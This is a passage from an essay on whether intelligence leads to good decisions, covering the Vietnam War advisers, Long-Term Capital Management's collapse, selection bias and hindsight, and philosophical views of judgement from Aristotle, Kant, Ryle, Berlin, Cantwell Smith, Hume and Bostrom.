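### Vietnam

Several of the same advisers later helped to take the United States into a much larger war. The number of American military personnel in South Vietnam rose from about 23,000 at the end of 1964 to more than half a million four years later. The war killed more than 58,000 Americans and well over a million Vietnamese, and it ended in 1975 with the communist victory that the United States had fought to prevent.

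The journalist David Halberstam ironically called these men "the best and the brightest" in the title of his 1972 book. In one of his stories, Vice President Lyndon Johnson comes back from an early meeting of Kennedy's cabinet and tells his old friend Sam Rayburn, the Speaker of the House, how brilliant everyone is. Rayburn says he would feel better if just one of them had once run for sheriff. Halberstam thought the men were quick and articulate but lacked the wisdom that comes from hard experience.

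Rayburn was right that they lacked political experience, but having it wouldn't necessarily have led to better decisions. Johnson, who made the largest decisions of the war, had spent more than twenty years in Congress and was one of the most skilful politicians of his time.

Janis thought Johnson's advisers suffered from groupthink too. In autumn 1964 some officials predicted that six weeks of bombing would persuade North Vietnam to seek peace talks. When someone asked what would happen if it didn't, the answer was that another four weeks would be enough. The main bombing campaign began the following March and lasted more than three and a half years.

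By 1966 Johnson and a small group of advisers were choosing bombing targets over lunch on Tuesdays. They considered the military advantage, the risk to American aircraft and pilots, the danger of drawing other countries into the war, and the likely civilian deaths. Janis says they averaged these factors much as teachers average marks. He suspected that putting civilian deaths on the checklist made the group feel morally justified, though he admitted the evidence for this was thin.

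Averaging the scores would have been a mistake even if every score had been right. Suppose a target gets 9 out of 10 on each of the first three factors but only 1 for sparing civilians. Its average is 7, so it ranks above a target that gets 6 on everything. Averaging the scores this way means deciding that military gains can make up for almost any number of dead civilians, and a group can make that decision without discussing it.

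McNamara, secretary of defense from 1961 to 1968, listed eleven causes of the Vietnam disaster in his memoir *In Retrospect* (1995). He said he and his colleagues had exaggerated the danger to the United States, underestimated Vietnamese nationalism, and known very little about the region's history and politics. They had expected too much of modern weapons, failed to discuss the war frankly with Congress and the public, and not accepted that some problems have no immediate solution. He also wrote that the United States has no right to shape every nation as it chooses.

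Most of the eleven concern information and overconfidence, and a few concern goals. None is an error in calculation, and McNamara was famous for his command of statistics. He thought that he and his colleagues had erred in judgement, not in their values.

### Did the leaders know the odds?

Leslie Gelb and Richard Betts gave a different explanation in *The Irony of Vietnam* (1979). Gelb had directed the Pentagon Papers, the government's secret history of the war. He and Betts argued that the decision-making system worked, because officials gave successive presidents fairly realistic estimates and a range of options. In their view, the policy failed because each president assumed he must not lose South Vietnam. Each did roughly the minimum he thought necessary to avoid losing it and left the problem to his successor.

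Documents from the period support much of this. In May 1964 Johnson told Bundy on the telephone that he didn't think Vietnam was worth fighting for but didn't think the United States could get out. In February 1965 Bundy recommended sustained bombing, though he put its chances of success between 25% and 75%. He thought it would be worthwhile even if it failed, because nobody could then accuse the government of not having done all it could. That November McNamara recommended more troops, but warned of an even chance of a stalemate in early 1967 and said a thousand Americans a month might be dying by then.

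If Gelb and Betts are right, a president could calculate well and still escalate. Suppose he rates the political damage from withdrawal at 100. He thinks escalation has a one-in-three chance of success, with damage of 20, and a two-in-three chance of failure, with damage of 110. The expected damage from escalation is ⅓ × 20 + ⅔ × 110 = 80, so he escalates although he expects to fail. This may be perfectly rational given his goals, but he is counting mainly political damage, and most of the people the war kills are not voters.

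Their explanation fits the decisions of 1964 and 1965 better than some later ones. Townsend Hoopes, a senior Air Force official under Johnson, said that the adviser Walt Rostow kept the group optimistic by picking favourable details from new reports and inventing forecasts. Rostow had been a Rhodes Scholar and a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. If Hoopes described him fairly, this very able man had a severe case of myside bias, and it influenced people who were deciding whether to continue the war.

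The Vietnam decisions failed partly because American leaders knew little about the country and were overconfident about American power, but their goals and political incentives probably mattered more. Better estimates would not have changed the policy much if the presidents knew they might fail and preferred a long war to an early defeat.

### Long-Term Capital Management

The investment fund Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) had the simpler aim of making money. John Meriwether, who had led a very successful group of bond traders at the bank Salomon Brothers, started it with several former colleagues. His partners included Robert Merton and Myron Scholes, who shared the Nobel Prize in economics in 1997, and a former vice chairman of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank.

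LTCM looked for pairs of similar assets with different prices. One pair was shares in Royal Dutch and Shell, two companies that divided the income of a single oil business in a fixed ratio of 60 to 40. Royal Dutch shares cost about 8% more than this ratio implied. LTCM bought Shell shares and "shorted" Royal Dutch shares, which means that it sold borrowed shares and would have to buy them back later. If the gap closed, LTCM would make a profit whether oil shares overall rose or fell.

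Such gaps are usually small, so LTCM used borrowed money to make large profits from them. *Hedge Funds, Leverage, and the Lessons of Long-Term Capital Management* (1999), by the President's Working Group on Financial Markets, is the official account of what followed. After fees, the fund earned about 40% in both 1995 and 1996, and slightly less than 20% in 1997. At the end of 1997 it returned $2.7 billion to its investors but kept its positions about as large as before. This left $4.8 billion of capital to support its assets, which came to more than $125 billion by August 1998.

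Leverage, the ratio of assets to capital, was therefore more than 25 to 1. At that ratio, a 1% gain on the assets increases the capital by a quarter, and a 4% loss wipes it out. The ratio rises as losses reduce the capital. The fund lost $1.8 billion in August alone, leaving $2.3 billion in capital and assets worth about 54 times that amount.

The losses followed Russia's decision on 17 August to devalue the rouble and stop paying some of its debts. Frightened investors worldwide sold risky assets and bought safe ones that were easy to sell. LTCM mostly held the less popular asset in each pair and had sold the more popular one short, expecting the price gaps to close, but these trades widened them.

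By late September the fund was close to bankruptcy. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York feared that a sudden collapse would damage other markets, so it brought the fund's main creditors together. Fourteen firms put in about $3.6 billion for 90% of the fund. No public money was involved, and the firms later made a profit, according to the London Review of Books' *Fear in the Markets*.

### What the fund's risk model missed

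LTCM's partners thought the fund was safe because it held many unrelated positions, which were unlikely to lose money together. The benefit of spreading risk depends on the correlation between the positions. If there are *n* equally risky positions and each pair has a correlation of *r*, the standard deviation of their combined result is √(*n* + *n*(*n* − 1)*r*) times that of one position. LTCM had thirteen major positions that summer. If they had been equally risky, the formula would give these results:

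| Correlation between positions | Risk of all thirteen, compared with one position |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.6 times |
| 0.1 (the most LTCM had usually observed) | 5.3 times |
| 0.3 (what LTCM assumed, to be cautious) | 7.7 times |
| 0.7 (during the crisis) | 11.1 times |

The correlations in the table come from *Arbitrage*, by the sociologist Donald MacKenzie, who interviewed several of the partners. He argues that they didn't trust their models blindly. They had built many of the models themselves and knew that they were approximations. When estimating risk, they deliberately assumed it was higher than they had observed. They also worked out what would happen to the fund if the stock market crashed or Europe's plan for a single currency failed.

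These precautions were far too small. LTCM's model implied that the fund's value would vary by 14.5% a year, or about 4.2% a month. In August the fund lost 44%, more than ten times that monthly figure. Raising the correlations in the model from 0.3 to 0.7 would increase the expected monthly variation only to about 6%, and the loss was more than seven times that. Individual prices must therefore also have moved much further than the partners had allowed for.

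Jacobs (1999) treats LTCM's collapse as a case of overconfidence in mathematical models. The President's Working Group also concluded that the models had underestimated the risk, and noted that LTCM was diversified across countries but not across strategies. It was betting in many markets that the gap between safe and risky assets would shrink, so the bets failed together when the same fear affected all these markets.

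MacKenzie thinks imitation made the losses worse. LTCM's success encouraged other banks and funds to look for the same gaps, and many ended up with similar positions. In July 1998 Salomon Brothers closed its American arbitrage desk and began to sell what it held. After the Russian default, other traders who were losing money had to sell too. Each sale moved prices further against everyone who still held such positions, which forced some of them to sell as well.

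He tested this explanation with swap spreads, the gaps between interest rates on certain contracts among banks and rates on government bonds. A rush to safety should widen these spreads everywhere. LTCM and its imitators had bet on narrower spreads in the United States and Britain, and LTCM had bet on a wider one in France. Traders abandoning these bets should instead push spreads up in the first two countries and down in France. Between early summer and September, the spreads rose by 0.23 percentage points in the United States, 0.40 in Britain and only 0.06 in France.

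MacKenzie could find data for nine of LTCM's thirteen positions, and all nine fitted his explanation. Five of them conflicted with the idea that a rush to safety alone was responsible. This is fairly good evidence for imitation, but the price data came from Meriwether's next company, and LTCM's former partners had an interest in an explanation that blamed other traders.

The partners could have predicted that others would copy them, and they knew that some did. MacKenzie reports that they had allowed for a small rise in correlations as a result. The fund had enough leverage to need a proper estimate of the effect, but it lacked the necessary information about what dozens of competitors owned and how quickly they would sell.

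### Who was checking the able people?

MacKenzie points out that LTCM's leverage of about 27 to 1 in early 1998 was no higher than the average for the five largest American investment banks. But banks have other sources of income, and the Working Group thought that LTCM's exposure to some market risks was probably several times that of major dealers' trading portfolios.

The partners could have used less leverage. If they had kept the $2.7 billion they returned in 1997, the same losses would have left the fund with about $3 billion in late September instead of about $0.4 billion. They returned the money to earn a higher percentage return on a smaller amount of capital. The Working Group noted that this incentive encouraged them to borrow more, and that deciding how much risk a firm can bear ultimately depends on its managers' judgement, whatever the models show.

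Nobody outside the fund effectively limited its borrowing. LTCM told its lenders little about its positions, and they accepted this partly because of the partners' reputation and past success. *Long-Term Capital Management*, a US government audit, reports that examinations after the crisis showed that banks and brokers had poorly managed the risk of lending to the fund. People known to be very able may therefore escape checks that others would face. If so, a reputation for intelligence can make a disaster larger, even when intelligence makes mistakes less likely.

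LTCM's calculations about long-run value were often correct. The gap between Royal Dutch and Shell rose from 8% to as much as 17% during the crisis, but it had disappeared by the spring of 2001. The fund failed because it had poor information about other traders, had an incentive to borrow, and was overconfident about how long it could wait.

### Nobel laureates

Merton and Scholes were working in their own field, but other Nobel laureates have been badly wrong outside theirs. Linus Pauling, who won the prizes for chemistry and peace, promoted large doses of vitamin C as a treatment for colds and cancer. Kary Mullis, who won the chemistry prize for a method of copying DNA, denied that HIV causes AIDS. William Shockley, whose IQ score had been too low for Terman's study, spent his later years arguing that Black Americans were genetically less intelligent than white Americans. But nobody has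 compared how often laureates and other scientists hold such views. About a thousand people have won Nobel Prizes, so ten or twenty laureates with such views would be only 1% or 2% of them. Journalists also ask laureates about subjects they know little about and print the answers, so their mistaken opinions become better known than the same opinions held by other people.

### What can a list of disasters prove?

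The three disasters have the same problem as evidence. Very able people make most of the important decisions in governments and large financial firms, so they will be responsible for most of the disasters even if they are unusually good at avoiding them. Suppose that groups of able people make 900 out of 1,000 important decisions, and that other groups make the rest:

| | Decisions | Failure rate | Disasters |
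|---|---|---|---|
| Able groups | 900 | 5% | 45 |
| Other groups | 100 | 10% | 10 |

In this example, intelligence halves the risk of disaster, but able groups still cause 45 of the 55 disasters, or 82%. Someone who studied only the disasters might conclude that intelligence was dangerous. To see that it lowers the risk, they would also need to know about the 945 decisions that did not end in disaster.

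Researchers call this mistake selecting on the outcome. It also affects explanations such as groupthink. Suppose people kept quiet about their doubts in 44 of the 55 disasters and 756 of the 945 successes. Both proportions are 80%, so silence made no difference to the result, but someone who studied only the disasters could mistake it for a cause. The management researchers Ramon Aldag and Sally Fuller complained in 1993 that most of the support for groupthink came from looking back at failures rather than comparing good decisions with bad ones.

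A fair comparison would also have to allow for how hard the decisions were. The best surgeons may lose more patients than average surgeons because they get the hardest cases. A president deals with problems that less senior people couldn't solve, so a higher failure rate among presidents and their advisers wouldn't show that they were worse at deciding.

### Hindsight

Anyone who studies a disaster knows how it ended, which makes the warnings look clearer than they were. In a 1975 study, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff asked people to read about a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and to estimate the probability of four possible outcomes. He told some of them beforehand which outcome had supposedly happened. They gave that outcome a higher probability than people who had not been told, even when he asked them to answer as if they didn't know.

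A few days before the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor, an intelligence officer told Admiral Kimmel that he had lost track of the Japanese aircraft carriers. Kimmel joked that they might be about to sail round Diamond Head, the headland near Honolulu. They were in fact on their way to Hawaii. Janis treats the joke as a sign of groupthink, but American intelligence had lost track of the carriers several times before in 1941, and no attack had followed. Kimmel may still have been careless, though to judge that fairly we would have to count those earlier occasions too.

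Hindsight also makes it hard to tell a bad decision from an unlucky one. An invasion with a 30% chance of success would fail seven times out of ten, so the failure in Cuba doesn't show that the 30% estimate was wrong. The better criticism is that Kennedy never got the estimate as a number, and nobody gave him a new estimate after planners moved the landing site away from the mountains.

### The decisions that went well

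Good decisions leave less of a record, especially decisions not to act. In 1954 President Eisenhower decided not to send American aircraft to rescue the French army at Dien Bien Phu, in northern Vietnam. Sending them might have brought the United States into a war there a decade earlier than it did. Far fewer people have heard of this decision than of the ones Kennedy's advisers got wrong.

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 is an exception, because it is famous and usually counted as a success. American spy planes had photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites in Cuba. On the first day, most of Kennedy's advisers favoured bombing them. After several days of argument, Kennedy chose a naval blockade instead. The Soviet Union withdrew the missiles after Kennedy promised publicly not to invade Cuba and privately to remove American missiles from Turkey.

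Janis thought the two groups had essentially the same members and differed in how they worked. After the Bay of Pigs, Kennedy encouraged his advisers to challenge one another, brought in outside experts and had smaller groups develop competing plans. He also stayed away from some meetings so that people would speak more freely. Beckner's *Decision-Making during Crisis* compares the two Cuban cases with Kennedy's policy in Vietnam, and finds worse decision-making where there was more groupthink. That is partly true by definition, since failing to examine alternatives is both a sign of groupthink and a poor way to decide.

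The comparison isn't a controlled experiment, because other things had changed by 1962. Bissell and Allen Dulles, the former head of the CIA, had left, and the remaining advisers had learnt from a humiliating failure. In 1961 they were reviewing a plan the CIA had worked on for a year, but in 1962 they could start with an open question. They were also lucky. On 27 October Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American plane without permission from Moscow, and Kennedy might have retaliated. The Americans didn't know that about 40,000 Soviet troops were on the island, or that these troops had short-range nuclear weapons to use against an invasion.

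Still, Kennedy, McNamara, Bundy and Rusk can't have become much more intelligent in eighteen months. Their ability was high both times, so it wasn't enough to ensure a good decision. This counts against any version of the good-use claim on which intelligence guarantees one. Their ability may still have helped in 1962, when they had to work out how the Soviet leaders would respond to a bombing raid, a blockade or a private offer, but nobody knows what a less able group would have done with the same photographs.

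## What is judgement, if it is not more reasoning power?

Many people would say that Kennedy's advisers did better in the missile crisis than over the Bay of Pigs because they showed better judgement. They were no cleverer by then, so this explains the improvement only if judgement involves more than cleverness. Several philosophers have argued that it does, but they disagree about what else it involves.

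### Aristotle on cleverness and practical wisdom

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle distinguished cleverness from practical wisdom. Cleverness is the ability to find and take the steps that lead to a goal, whatever the goal is. Practical wisdom requires cleverness, but it also requires good goals. A swindler who plans carefully and gets a pensioner's savings has reasoned correctly from his goal, but Aristotle would deny that he deliberated well, because he has got himself "a great evil".

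Aristotle thought that nobody could have practical wisdom without being a good person. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. Reasoning about what to do starts from a premise about the goal, such as "the best thing here is to treat both sisters fairly".
2. Cleverness takes a person from this premise to an action, but does not supply the premise.
3. Only a good person sees which goals are best, because vice distorts people's view of them.
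4. So practical wisdom requires good character as well as cleverness.

The third step is doubtful, because a man who cheats his sister out of an inheritance may know that sharing it would be better. Aristotle has a partial answer. He distinguishes understanding, which is the ability to judge what someone ought to do, from practical wisdom, which also directs a person to do it. The man has understanding at most. But this reply makes Aristotle's conclusion partly a matter of definition.

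Aristotle also seems to argue in a circle. He says that practical wisdom requires good character and that good character in the full sense requires practical wisdom, so it is hard to see how anyone could acquire either. He replies that people start with natural tendencies, such as boldness, which can do harm until reason guides them. He compares such a person to a strong body that cannot see and falls heavily. Character and practical wisdom can then develop together.

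Judgement takes time to develop because decisions concern particular cases. Someone who knows that light meats are healthy, but not which meats are light, will do less for a patient than someone who knows only that chicken is healthy. Aristotle observed that young people can be excellent mathematicians, but he thought they lacked the experience for practical wisdom. If he was right, a person can have ability and good goals but still lack judgement.

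He also denied that practical wisdom is a skill. A pianist who plays a wrong note on purpose is a better pianist than one who does so by mistake. But someone who treats a friend badly on purpose shows less practical wisdom than someone who does so by mistake. Intelligence, as psychologists measure it, is like the pianist's skill, since deliberately failing an IQ test doesn't make a person less intelligent.

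### Kant's regress of rules

In *The Analytic of Principles*, part of his *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), Immanuel Kant defines judgement as the ability to tell whether a case falls under a rule. He argues, without relying on good character, that more rules cannot replace this ability. Suppose a hospital tells a new doctor to send home patients who are well enough. She asks how to tell, and the hospital gives her a second rule, that a patient is well enough if he can look after himself. She must then decide whether this applies to a man who can dress himself but forgets to eat. Another rule about eating would raise the same problem. However many rules she gets, she must eventually apply one without a further rule for how to apply it.

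Kant concluded that judgement is a talent that people can practise but nobody can teach. A physician might know the rules of medicine well enough to teach them and still misapply them, because he lacks the talent or has had too little practice with real cases. Kant thought examples sharpen judgement, but warned that they rarely fit a rule exactly and can lead people to use rules as formulas. He wrote that a lack of judgement is what people ordinarily call stupidity, and that it has no remedy, even in learned people. Binet and Simon later said something similar.

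The regress argument is convincing, but Kant drew too much from it. It shows that applying rules has to end in something other than consulting a rule. People could learn to do this, and a machine could do it too. A computer carries out its instructions because of how its circuits work, without consulting further instructions on how to do so. A neural network can learn to recognise tumours from thousands of labelled X-rays, although nobody has written a rule for what a tumour looks like. One could object that the network still follows a very complicated mathematical rule, but the brain may do so too, and Kant's argument concerns rules that a person consults, not regularities in how her brain works.

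Kant's argument applies to sums as much as to medicine, since a child who knows the rule for carrying still has to see that a particular column needs it. Nobody could do well on an intelligence test without judgement in this sense, so the regress gives us little reason to think judgement is a separate faculty that very intelligent people might lack.

### Ryle on knowing how

The British philosopher Gilbert Ryle used a similar regress in *The Concept of Mind* (1949) against the "intellectualist legend", the view that acting intelligently means first considering some truth about what to do and then acting on it. Ryle pointed out that people can also consider truths intelligently or stupidly. A chess player may think hard about a maxim that has nothing to do with her position. If every intelligent act required an earlier intelligent act of thinking, nobody could ever begin.

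The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* sets out a version of the argument with four premises:

1. When someone does something, she uses her knowledge of how to do it.
2. Knowing how to do something consists in knowing some fact.
3. To use her knowledge of a fact, she has to consider the fact.
4. Considering a fact is itself something she does.

A cook who makes an omelette uses her knowledge of how to make one. If this is knowledge of a fact, she has to consider the fact before she can act on it. But she also has to know how to consider it, which means knowing and considering another fact, and so on without end, so she could never start cooking. Since cooks do make omelettes, at least one of these assumptions is false. Ryle rejected the assumption that knowing how to do something is knowing a fact.

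His critics fault the other premises. Carl Ginet rejected the third, observing that people leaving a room use their knowledge that turning the knob opens the door, but don't think about it. Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson argued that the first premise is true only of intentional actions. A clown who tumbles on purpose uses know-how, while a clumsy person who falls over does not. A driver can brake at a red light without intending to consider the fact that the light is red, so considering it requires no further know-how, and the regress stops.

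Ryle's defenders answer that much of the driver's intelligence lies in these automatic steps, because she has to pick out the relevant fact at the right moment. Ellen Fridland's *Problems with Intellectualism* argues that Stanley cannot explain skilled action by appealing to automatic mechanisms. Julia Tanney's *Some Problems in Contemporary Work on Knowing-How and Knowing-That*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, adds that such a mechanism leaves the driver's success mysterious and makes it unclear what her grasp of the fact contributes. Hertzberg's *Acting Automatically* (2023) draws the more modest conclusion that people must be able to use at least some skills without following instructions, which seems right.

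Ryle also said that telling a stupid player a set of truths, whatever they were, would not make him a clever one. Someone can watch a swimmer, learn that this is a way to swim, and still drown. By the same reasoning, a new secretary of defense could memorise McNamara's eleven lessons from Vietnam and still repeat his mistakes. This is a good argument against treating intelligence as a store of truths. But defenders of the single-power view can agree with Ryle that intelligence is an ability, because they treat it as a kind of strength.

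### Berlin on the statesman's gift

The philosopher Isaiah Berlin thought that some very intelligent people lack judgement. In his essay on political judgement, Berlin (1996) asks what Bismarck knew that Joseph II of Austria did not. He considered Joseph politically inept, though probably better read and more distinguished intellectually than Bismarck. Bismarck could take in many small, changing facts about people and see how they fitted together. Berlin compared this gift to a novelist's, and thought that Newton, Einstein and Russell conspicuously lacked it.

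Berlin doubted that a science of politics could replace judgement. A statesman in a crisis could ask experts to collect similar cases from history and find the laws behind them. But few cases would be similar enough, and once the experts had removed whatever was unique to each, what was left would be too vague to help. The statesman would also have no time, like a driver in desperate haste who comes to a rickety bridge and can't stop to do the engineering. Berlin welcomed science wherever it worked, but thought that scientific training often makes people worse at politics, because they expect the methods of their own field to work everywhere.

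Horcher (2026) mentions an earlier comparison of Berlin's account with Aristotle's practical philosophy. Berlin and Aristotle agree that particular cases are important, but disagree about whether good political judgement requires good character. Berlin thought that wicked statesmen could have excellent political judgement, whereas Aristotle would have called them merely clever.

In his 2024 article *Isaiah Berlin and the Aesthetics of Judgment*, the political theorist Steven Smith complains that Berlin never decided whether judgement is a skill people can learn or a gift. Smith also thinks success is a poor test of it. He imagines a baseball manager who checks the statistics, talks to his tired pitcher and the catcher, and brings on a replacement. The replacement immediately gives up a home run and loses the game, but the manager's judgement was still sound.

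Berlin remarked that people of good judgement seem to be luckier than others. Luck alone could explain some reputations for good judgement. If 1,000 leaders each made five important decisions by tossing a coin, with an even chance of being right each time, about 31 of them would get all five right. Historians might well credit these 31 with a special gift. Berlin chose most of his statesmen for their success, which again selects on the outcome, so his essay can't rule out that some of them were lucky. To do that, he would have needed to predict who would judge well and then check how their later decisions turned out.

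### Cantwell Smith on reckoning

The philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith applied a similar contrast to machines. In *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) he distinguished judgement from "reckoning", which covers every kind of calculation computers do. The University of Toronto, where he taught, summarises his idea of judgement as dispassionate, deliberative thought grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action. Schrier's review, *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence by Brian Cantwell Smith*, explains that Smith did not think a lack of computing power was the obstacle to genuine machine intelligence.

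In Scientific American's *What's Still Lacking in Artificial Intelligence*, he says that if his coffee cup seemed to leap two inches into the air, he would not believe it, because cups don't do that. He would suspect that he had blinked or that somebody had jostled the desk. He thinks someone with judgement checks her ideas against the world and gives up those that don't fit. He argues that this requires her to care about the truth and to have something at stake. Judgement also can't come from instructions alone. People leave their children with adults because a child might let something terrible happen and then protest that she did everything she was told.

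Cantwell Smith predicted in his book that neither deep learning nor any other method then proposed would "lead to genuine intelligence" (quoted in *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI*). He also denied that faster processors, more data and better algorithms would bring deep-learning systems to human level.

This looks much weaker as a forecast of performance than it did in 2019. He described deep-learning systems as good at shallow inference from large amounts of data, and older logic programs as good at long chains of reasoning. But in July 2025, experimental language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which require long proofs. GPT-6 Astra has since done well at ARC-AGI-3's games, which come without instructions. Programming systems now run the code they write and, when it fails, revise their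 diagnosis of the fault, which is at least a limited way of checking ideas against the world.

But Cantwell Smith's claim was about caring as well as performance. A machine could pass every test and still not care whether its answers were true. The computer scientist Terry Winograd makes a related complaint in his endorsement of Cantwell Smith's *Computational Reflections*. He thinks generative AI's lack of lived meaning makes it less suitable for work that requires understanding, care and responsibility. No test score could refute the part of Cantwell Smith's claim that concerns caring, so that part depends on whether judgement requires it.

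It is not obvious that good judgement requires caring about the result. Caring gives people a reason to check their facts, but it can also make them see what they hope to see, as it may have done for Ruth, who cared a great deal about her friend's restaurant. A bored referee may still get every decision right. If a machine reliably checked its ideas for some other reason, caring might matter less for the quality of its decisions than for whether anyone could hold it responsible for them.

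### Are bad goals a failure of intelligence?

Many philosophers would say that Aristotle and Cantwell Smith ask too much of intelligence. David Hume argued in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that reason can tell people what is true and how to get what they want, but not what to want in the end. Reason can correct a desire that depends on a mistake. A man who wants a fruit because he thinks it is delicious will stop wanting it when he learns that it isn't. But if no such mistake is involved, Hume said, it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of one's finger.

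Bostrom applied a similar idea to machines in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). His orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence, meaning skill at prediction and planning, could be combined with more or less any final goal. "Orthogonal" means at right angles, like the axes of a graph, where a point's position on one axis does not limit its position on the other.

Chess programs show why this is plausible. A program searches for moves that lead to high-scoring positions, and its programmers give checkmate the highest score. If they reversed the scoring, the same program would search just as skilfully for ways to lose, because nothing in the search makes winning the better goal.

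There are good reasons to define intelligence this way. Psychologists can measure it without first agreeing about ethics, and we can call a poisoner intelligent without praising her. The definition also discourages complacency, because someone who believes that every very intelligent mind must have good goals may not check whether a particular one does.

The thesis is only about which combinations are possible, so intelligent people might still have better goals on average, for example because a good education improves both. A more fundamental objection is that there may be moral truths that anyone who fully understood them would want to act on. Bostrom replies that a mind could be superb at planning and still lack another faculty it would need to understand those truths. Aristotle could accept most of this. Bostrom's "intelligence" is close to what Aristotle called cleverness, and the faculty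 that a brilliant but wicked planner might lack is close to practical wisdom.

### Or is judgement intelligence applied to hard problems?

Another reply to Aristotle and Berlin is that judgement is ordinary intelligence under difficult conditions. People speak of judgement when there is little evidence or time and nobody can say exactly how they reached the answer. Herbert Simon, who studied chess masters, argued that intuition is simply recognition. A master has seen so many positions that a new one brings a good move to mind. Bismarck's sense of how the French would react could also be recognition, learnt over decades in politics and diplomacy. On this view, people with more ability should have better judgement, because they learn more from the same experience. Hunter's results fit this, since employees' test scores predicted performance best in the most complex jobs.

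There is also evidence that experts overrate their ability to judge particular cases. William Grove and colleagues (2000) combined 136 studies that compared experts' own predictions about people's health or behaviour with those produced by formulas or other fixed procedures. The fixed procedures were about 10% more accurate on average. This is a problem for Berlin's view that theories cannot even partly replace a gift for taking in the whole situation. But a formula needs many past cases with known outcomes, which a statesman rarely has, and somebody has to choose what it should predict.

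Thin evidence also limits what extra ability can do. Suppose a minister must choose between two policies, and even perfect reasoning from the available evidence would identify the better one only 60% of the time. Tossing a coin would identify it 50% of the time, so perfect reasoning adds only ten percentage points. With complete evidence, it could add fifty. If judgement is reasoning from thin evidence, then more ability brings better judgement, but the benefit may be small. The minister might gain more by waiting for more evidence, or by choosing a policy she can reverse.

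Myside bias is a more serious problem for this view. Judgement surely includes noticing when one's own wishes are distorting the evidence, and more able people seem no better at this unless someone prompts them.

These two defences of intelligence support different conclusions. Anyone who says the poisoner's goals show no defect of intelligence concedes that a more intelligent mind may do more harm, so she can't also claim that intelligence guarantees good decisions. If judgement is instead ordinary intelligence applied to hard problems, the good-use claim still holds, but only because there is no separate faculty for intelligent people to lack. Extending this view to the choice of goals means treating that choice as a problem that ability helps to solve, which Hume denied. To be consistent, a defender who uses Hume's reply for clever villains and Simon's for wise leaders would have to say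 which parts of a decision each reply covers.

### When should a doctor stop treatment?

Suppose an 81-year-old retired bus driver has been on a ventilator for twelve days after pneumonia. He is unconscious and left no instructions. His daughter wants the doctors to do everything they can, and his son thinks their father would have hated this treatment. The doctor in charge must recommend either continuing treatment for three more weeks or stopping now and keeping him comfortable.

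She has to read the situation. His lungs are slightly better, but his kidneys are getting worse. His daughter may be asking for everything because he would have wanted it, or because she is afraid of feeling guilty. Greater reasoning power could help a lot by combining the test results into a better estimate of his chances, comparing him with thousands of earlier patients, and suggesting what might be worrying his daughter. It couldn't supply facts that nobody has collected, so someone still has to ask his daughter.

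The doctor also has to weigh ends, by asking whether healing is still the right aim. Aristotle said that doctors deliberate about how to heal, not whether to. Suppose she thinks there is a 15% chance that three more weeks on the ventilator would get the man home, and that outcome is worth 100 compared with stopping now. If the weeks count as a loss of 10, continuing is worthwhile when the chance is above 10%, so her estimate favours continuing. If they count as a loss of 25, the chance has to be above 25%, so the same estimate favours stopping.

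Better reasoning would settle the matter if it moved the estimate to 3% or 40%, because the recommendation would then be the same however the discomfort was weighed. What the man would have chosen is also a question of fact, and better reasoning might help her work it out from what he said when his own father was dying. But if he never had a view, somebody has to decide how much three weeks of discomfort matter against a small chance of going home. Faster or more accurate planning and prediction won't settle that, though some deeper kind of moral reasoning might if Hume was wrong.

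Finally, she has to know when not to trust her own reasoning. Nicholas Christakis and Elizabeth Lamont (2000) asked 343 doctors to predict how long 468 terminally ill patients would live. Only 20% of the predictions were accurate, and 63% were too optimistic. Doctors who had known a patient longer made less accurate predictions. The bus driver's doctor has spent twelve days trying to save him, and may well be too hopeful.

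Extra reasoning power could supply part of this self-knowledge. If she kept a record of her predictions, she could calculate how far they were usually wrong and correct the next one. But she would have to suspect a problem before she started the record. If she interprets every small improvement too hopefully, thinking for longer may only give her more hopeful interpretations. A rule such as "be careful when you are attached to the patient" leads back to Kant's regress, because she must first recognise that she is attached. She could ask a colleague who has never met the man to look at the same charts, and the colleague would not need to be cleverer than she is.

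## How can good judgement be measured in people?

A doctor who checks her old predictions measures one part of her judgement. Psychologists have tried to measure judgement more generally by rating what people say about difficult problems in life, testing whether their decisions follow principles of rational choice, or comparing their predictions with what happens. A test of judgement should give people similar scores when they retake it, and those scores should predict something that intelligence scores don't.

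### Rated answers to problems in life

In the 1980s Paul Baltes and his colleagues in Berlin began to study wisdom as a kind of expertise about life. *Wisdom and Well-Being*, a chapter on wisdom research, quotes their definition, which includes insight into both the means and the ends of a good life. Their test should therefore cover the choice of goals, which intelligence tests leave out.

In the Berlin wisdom paradigm, people think aloud about a short description of a problem. One problem concerns a fifteen-year-old girl who wants to get married straight away. Trained raters then score each answer on five criteria:

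- knowledge of facts about people and their lives
- knowledge of how to deal with problems, for instance how to give advice
- awareness of how someone's age and circumstances affect the problem
- recognition that people have different values
- recognition that the future is uncertain, and ideas for coping with this

People get a low score if they simply say that no girl of fifteen should marry, and a higher one if they also ask whether she is dying or lives where early marriage is normal. In *Wisdom and value orientations*, ten students rated the answers, two for each criterion, and their combined ratings had a reliability of 0.85, where 1 would mean perfect consistency. So raters can learn to apply the criteria in much the same way.

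Robert Sternberg, who had criticised the idea of dysrationalia, proposed his balance theory of wisdom in 1998. He thinks wise people use what they know for the common good, and balance their own interests against those of other people and larger groups, in the short and long term. Suppose a firm asks an engineer to move abroad. She would have to consider her career, her husband's job, her children's friendships and the firm's needs. She could adapt to the situation by moving, change it by persuading the firm to let her work from home, or leave it by finding another employer. The theory explains why a clever swindler isn't wise, but it doesn't specify how much weight each interest should get, so a tester scoring the engineer's decision would have to supply the weights.

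Igor Grossmann and his colleagues asked Americans to read newspaper stories about social conflicts and tell an interviewer how they thought the conflicts would develop. The researchers gave higher scores to people who considered each side's perspective, expected things to change, predicted more than one possible outcome, admitted the limits of their knowledge, and looked for a compromise or another way to resolve the conflict.

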